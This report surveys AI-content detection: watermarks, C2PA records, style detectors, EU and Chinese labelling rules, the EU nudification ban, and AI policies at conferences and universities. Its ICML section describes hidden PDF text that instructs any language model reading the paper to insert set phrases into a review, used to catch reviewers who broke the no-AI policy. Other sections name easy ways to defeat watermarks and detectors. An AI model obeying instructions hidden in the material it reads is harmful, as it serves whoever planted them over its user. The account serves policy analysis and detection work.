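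A signed content record is a note attached to a file. Camera makers and photo-editing software use the main standard, C2PA, and Anthropic attaches such a record to the pictures Claude makes. The software computes a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the file, the hash no longer matches. This makes the record hard to forge, but it is very easy to lose because a screenshot doesn't copy it and many websites delete it on upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a notice in its description.

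Style detectors, such as Pangram and GPTZero, work without the cooperation of the model's maker. Their developers train a classifier on human and AI writing, and it learns the phrasing that AI models overuse. The detectors can therefore check text from any model, but they only estimate how closely it resembles AI writing.

| Tool | What a positive result shows | A simple way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
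| Text watermark | a particular company's model probably chose many of the words | have another model rewrite the text |
| C2PA record | the signer's software made or processed this exact file | take a screenshot |
| Style detector | the text resembles AI writing | rewrite it in a less typical style |

### How a detector finds a text watermark

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in Nature in 2024. Google had already added SynthID-Text to Gemini, and *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) calls this the first real-world use of a text watermark.

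1. The system combines the key with the last few tokens to produce a score of 0 or 1 for every possible next token, as if it had tossed a coin for each.
2. It draws two candidates according to the model's usual probabilities. Both may be the same token.
3. The candidate with the higher score wins, and chance decides a tie.

Suppose "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0. If the system draws one of each, it picks "overcast". The scores might be reversed after different words, so the model doesn't favour "overcast" overall.

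When the two candidates differ, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. If they are identical, choosing between them makes no difference, so the winner scores 1 half the time. If the candidates are identical in 60% of draws, marked text has an average score of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text.

To check a text, the detector uses the key to work out the scores again and adds them up. It doesn't need to run the model, as *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) points out. *TextSeal* (2026) gives the test as

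z = (S − Nμ₀) / (σ₀√N)

Here S is the total score, N is the number of scores, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of a single score in unmarked text, both 0.5 in this example. A 200-token text with 120 ones has a z of 20 / 7.07, or 2.8. Fewer than one in 300 unmarked texts would score that high.

The table assumes that the detector may wrongly flag at most one unmarked text in 1,000.

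| Length in tokens | Average ones, unmarked | Average ones, marked | Ones needed for a flag | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 37 | 3% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 123 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 600 | 550 | over 99.9% |

The real system needs less text because it runs a tournament with many rounds and gets a score from each, although *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) notes that later rounds add less evidence. Short texts still mostly go undetected unless the detector's owner accepts more false alarms.

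Editing a word also weakens the watermark in the words that follow, because each score depends on the words before it. If a score depends on its own token and the previous four, replacing one token in ten leaves only 59% of the scores intact (0.9⁵). The detector in the table would then catch about 73% of the 1,000-token texts.

Some texts hardly carry a watermark because the model has little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so both candidates for the next word will be the same. Computer code has the same problem, and so does text that a model has only proofread, since the human author wrote nearly all the words.

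An owner can choose the false positive rate in advance only if the formula describes unmarked text correctly. Google also developed a detector that learns from examples. *TextSeal* found that this detector became much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text and warned that a false positive could amount to a wrongful accusation.

### Why a missing mark proves little

A text with no detectable watermark may come from a person, an older Claude model or another company's model. It may also come from a model that watermarks its output, if the text was too short, too factual or too heavily edited. Anthropic's key cannot be used to distinguish these cases.

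Suppose a university has 1,000 essays, 500 by students and 500 by AI. Half the AI essays came from a model with a watermark, and a detector catches 90% of those with no false alarms. It flags 225 essays, all correctly. Of the 775 essays it passes, 275 are still by AI, or 35%, so a pass is only weak evidence that a student wrote the essay.

A positive result for the watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A student who asked Claude for an essay and a student who asked it to translate their own essay could get the same result.

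### How often style detectors are wrong

The most damaging figures for style detectors come from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classed 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many of the detectors measured how predictable the words were, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary.

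Newer products are far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of many kinds and lengths. Pangram had false positive and false negative rates close to zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text run through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI writing. It was the only detector that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without missing a lot of AI text. In its own test, the company also reports error rates well below 1% for non-native writers. The claim that AI writing can't be detected is therefore out of date, at least for the best tools.

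These rates come from texts that were clearly human or clearly AI. Many people now write a draft and have a model improve it. Someone has to decide how much improvement makes a text AI-generated before anyone can measure a detector's error rate on these mixed texts.

### Marking everything and labelling some of it

European law separates invisible marks from visible labels. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-detectable form. This blanket rule covers a birthday poem as well as a forged speech, but it is very light. The rule for visible labels is more targeted. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), only deepfakes and certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest need them. Text is exempt if a person or organisation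 takes real editorial responsibility for it.

The combination resembles CALEA, the American wiretapping law, because everyone's output carries the mark so that someone can later check a few cases. It seems to intrude much less on privacy, since Anthropic says its mark contains nothing about the user.

The European Commission published the details in a voluntary code of practice in June 2026, and about 190 organisations have signed it. The Commission and the EU's AI Board concluded that no single technique is robust, reliable, interoperable and effective enough to satisfy the law, so signatories generally have to use both signed records and watermarks. Plain text can't carry a signed record, so the requirements for it are simpler.

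China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require online platforms to check each file's metadata for a hidden label and tell users what they find. If the label is there, the platform must say that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the uploader declares that AI was used, the platform must say that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must say that the content is suspected to be AI-generated.

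| | EU, Article 50 | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | on AI output, with exceptions such as standard editing | in the metadata of AI-generated files |
| Visible label | deepfakes and some public-interest text | content from many AI services, including text, voices and realistic scenes |
| Who has duties | AI providers and those who publish the content | AI providers, platforms and users |
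| In force | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marks from older systems | 1 September 2025 |

China's three labels are a good example of a rule that accounts for a tool's uncertainty, because the wording is more tentative when the evidence is weaker. But a photographer whose real picture gets a "suspected" label may still lose the audience's trust. The hidden label contains a content number, which could help the authorities trace a file to a user if the provider keeps the right records.

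The order of events in Europe fits the measurement claim poorly. In Steinhardt's examples measurement led to regulation, but here regulation led companies to build the measuring tool. Legislators adopted Article 50 in 2024, when text watermarks were barely used outside the laboratory, and Anthropic says it added its own to comply with the law. The tool is still not quite finished. Anthropic said in August that a public way to check text would come "soon", and companies that signed the code have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across providers. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

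The watermark also covers more text than the law requires. The Commission's final guidelines exempt translations from marking, but Claude's translations carry a watermark because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own drafts could leave an AI signature on them. That is likely for translations, but much less so for light corrections. Anthropic also applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. A similar problem in June, when Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans, led to a shutdown, whereas this one adds a pattern to the text that readers can't see.

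### Bans on tools that make sexual images

On the day the grace period ended, the AI Act began to prohibit some AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. This much harsher rule carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

A ban like this can stem from weak detection or from a judgment that no use is acceptable, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reflects elements of both.

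For child abuse material, the judgment clearly matters most. The ban covers wholly synthetic images, and consent cannot make them lawful. It exempts work such as police investigations and compliance testing, so the EU avoided the problem that British testers had faced.

For images of adults, legality depends on consent, which no classifier can detect, so two identical pictures can differ in legality. Under the regulation, a company that sells a system intended for such images is therefore supposed to distribute it in a way that lets the company reliably collect and show the depicted person's consent. This means the law does not treat every use as unacceptable, even though the Commission's announcement calls it a "ban on nudification apps".

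The rule for general image generators is narrower. Selling one is illegal only if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce forbidden images without significant modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Companies may still develop models capable of producing such images. It is also legal to use a poorly protected generator to draw landscapes, or to get a forbidden image by accident.

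In this report's terms, that is mostly a targeted rule, and the regulation calls the prohibitions "closely tailored". But better filters could make it stricter. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so when one company builds a better filter, its competitors may have to match it or leave the market.

The ban was probably a response mainly to the misuse of Grok, X's chatbot, and doesn't seem to have been prompted by a new detector. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* records that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 didn't include the ban, and that the Council and Parliament added it in their positions in March 2026. Between those dates, X users had got Grok to undress women and children in pictures on a large scale.

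The United States had much the same technology but chose a different kind of rule. Its Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish such images and makes platforms remove them within 48 hours of a valid complaint, but does not ban the tools. A victim's complaint supplies the information about consent that a classifier lacks. By the time of a complaint, however, the image already exists and other people may have seen it.

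### Hidden phrases at a machine-learning conference

Academic conferences make and enforce their own rules every year, so they adapt to new detection tools faster than legislatures do. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used such a tool to enforce different AI rules for different reviewers.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML offered two policies because researchers disagreed about whether reviewers should use AI. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. ICML did not assign Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* adds that authors could require Policy A for their own papers, but then had to be willing to follow it when reviewing other papers.

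To catch violations, the organisers hid text in each paper's PDF that people wouldn't see but a language model would read. The text was an instruction to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers had picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs, so a human reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. People also checked every flagged review. The organisers calculated a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged any review under Policy A.

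They found 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers connected to 398 of these reviewers, who had been reviewing in return for submitting their own work. (An early version of the announcement linked the papers to all 506.)

This supports the measurement claim well. ICML could enforce its rules without banning AI for everyone, and it refused to rely on ordinary style detectors. But the tool was precise because it detected only careless cheating, in which a reviewer gives a model the whole PDF and pastes in its answer. The method was public for most of the review period, and a reviewer who knew about it could easily get around it. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, so some careless reviewers will have escaped detection too, and nobody knows how many violations the tool missed.

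The punishment was less precise than the detection, because rejecting a paper also hurt its other authors, who may not have known how their colleague was reviewing.

### Five papers and a video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, took nearly the opposite approach for 2027 and let everyone use AI. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the trouble is that people can now produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Such authors can't answer questions at the conference, and their papers could overwhelm the reviewers. A watermark wouldn't help identify these authors, because someone who used AI heavily may still understand the result.

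It is hard to check whether authors understand their papers but easy to count their submissions, so STOC limited each author to five. Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts this kind of quantity limit. The limit is over-inclusive because it stops a researcher from submitting a sixth good paper, and it does nothing about someone who submits one paper they don't understand.

STOC therefore also requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which a visible author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The video is an imperfect tool for detecting whether authors understand their work, because an author could rehearse an AI-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question.

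Checking the videos is also slow. The public list of submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take 694 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is feasible, but reviewers don't have to watch them and will probably save them for doubtful cases. The rise in submissions also shows that the cap is weak, because it can't prevent growth that comes from more authors.

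Other conferences use an author's record as a proxy for competence. CVPR, a computer vision conference, lets each author submit up to 25 papers in 2027, but only one of them can have no author who has previously published at an approved venue. The evidence for this proxy is decent. At the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, papers with no author among the reviewers were accepted at about half the usual rate. But that still includes many good papers, and such a limit affects newcomers most.

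### Universities return to the exam room

Universities faced a harder problem than ICML, because they couldn't hide instructions in every essay question for long and a false accusation can ruin a student's degree. Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, in August 2023. Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 1%, but Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so even at that rate it could have expected about 750 to be wrongly flagged. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin didn't explain how the detector reached its results, which left an accused student with little to argue against.

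Australian Catholic University dropped the same detector in March 2025. The broadcaster ABC reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals.

Many teachers went back to supervised, handwritten exams. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that sales of "blue books", the booklets American students write exams in, had risen by 80% at the University of California, Berkeley, over two academic years. An invigilator only needs to see whether a student is using a phone or laptop, and doesn't have to judge anybody's prose.

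The University of Sydney has made this a general system. Teachers can forbid AI in its supervised "secure" assessments, while students may use AI in its unsupervised "open" assessments. This is easier to enforce than a ban on AI in all coursework, but a supervised exam is a poor test of whether someone can research a subject for a month, and it disadvantages students who write slowly.

Better detectors have not so far reversed the move to exams. Pangram's low error rates might make false accusations less common, but students would still need a way to check the evidence, and teachers would still need to find out whether a student who used AI had learned anything.
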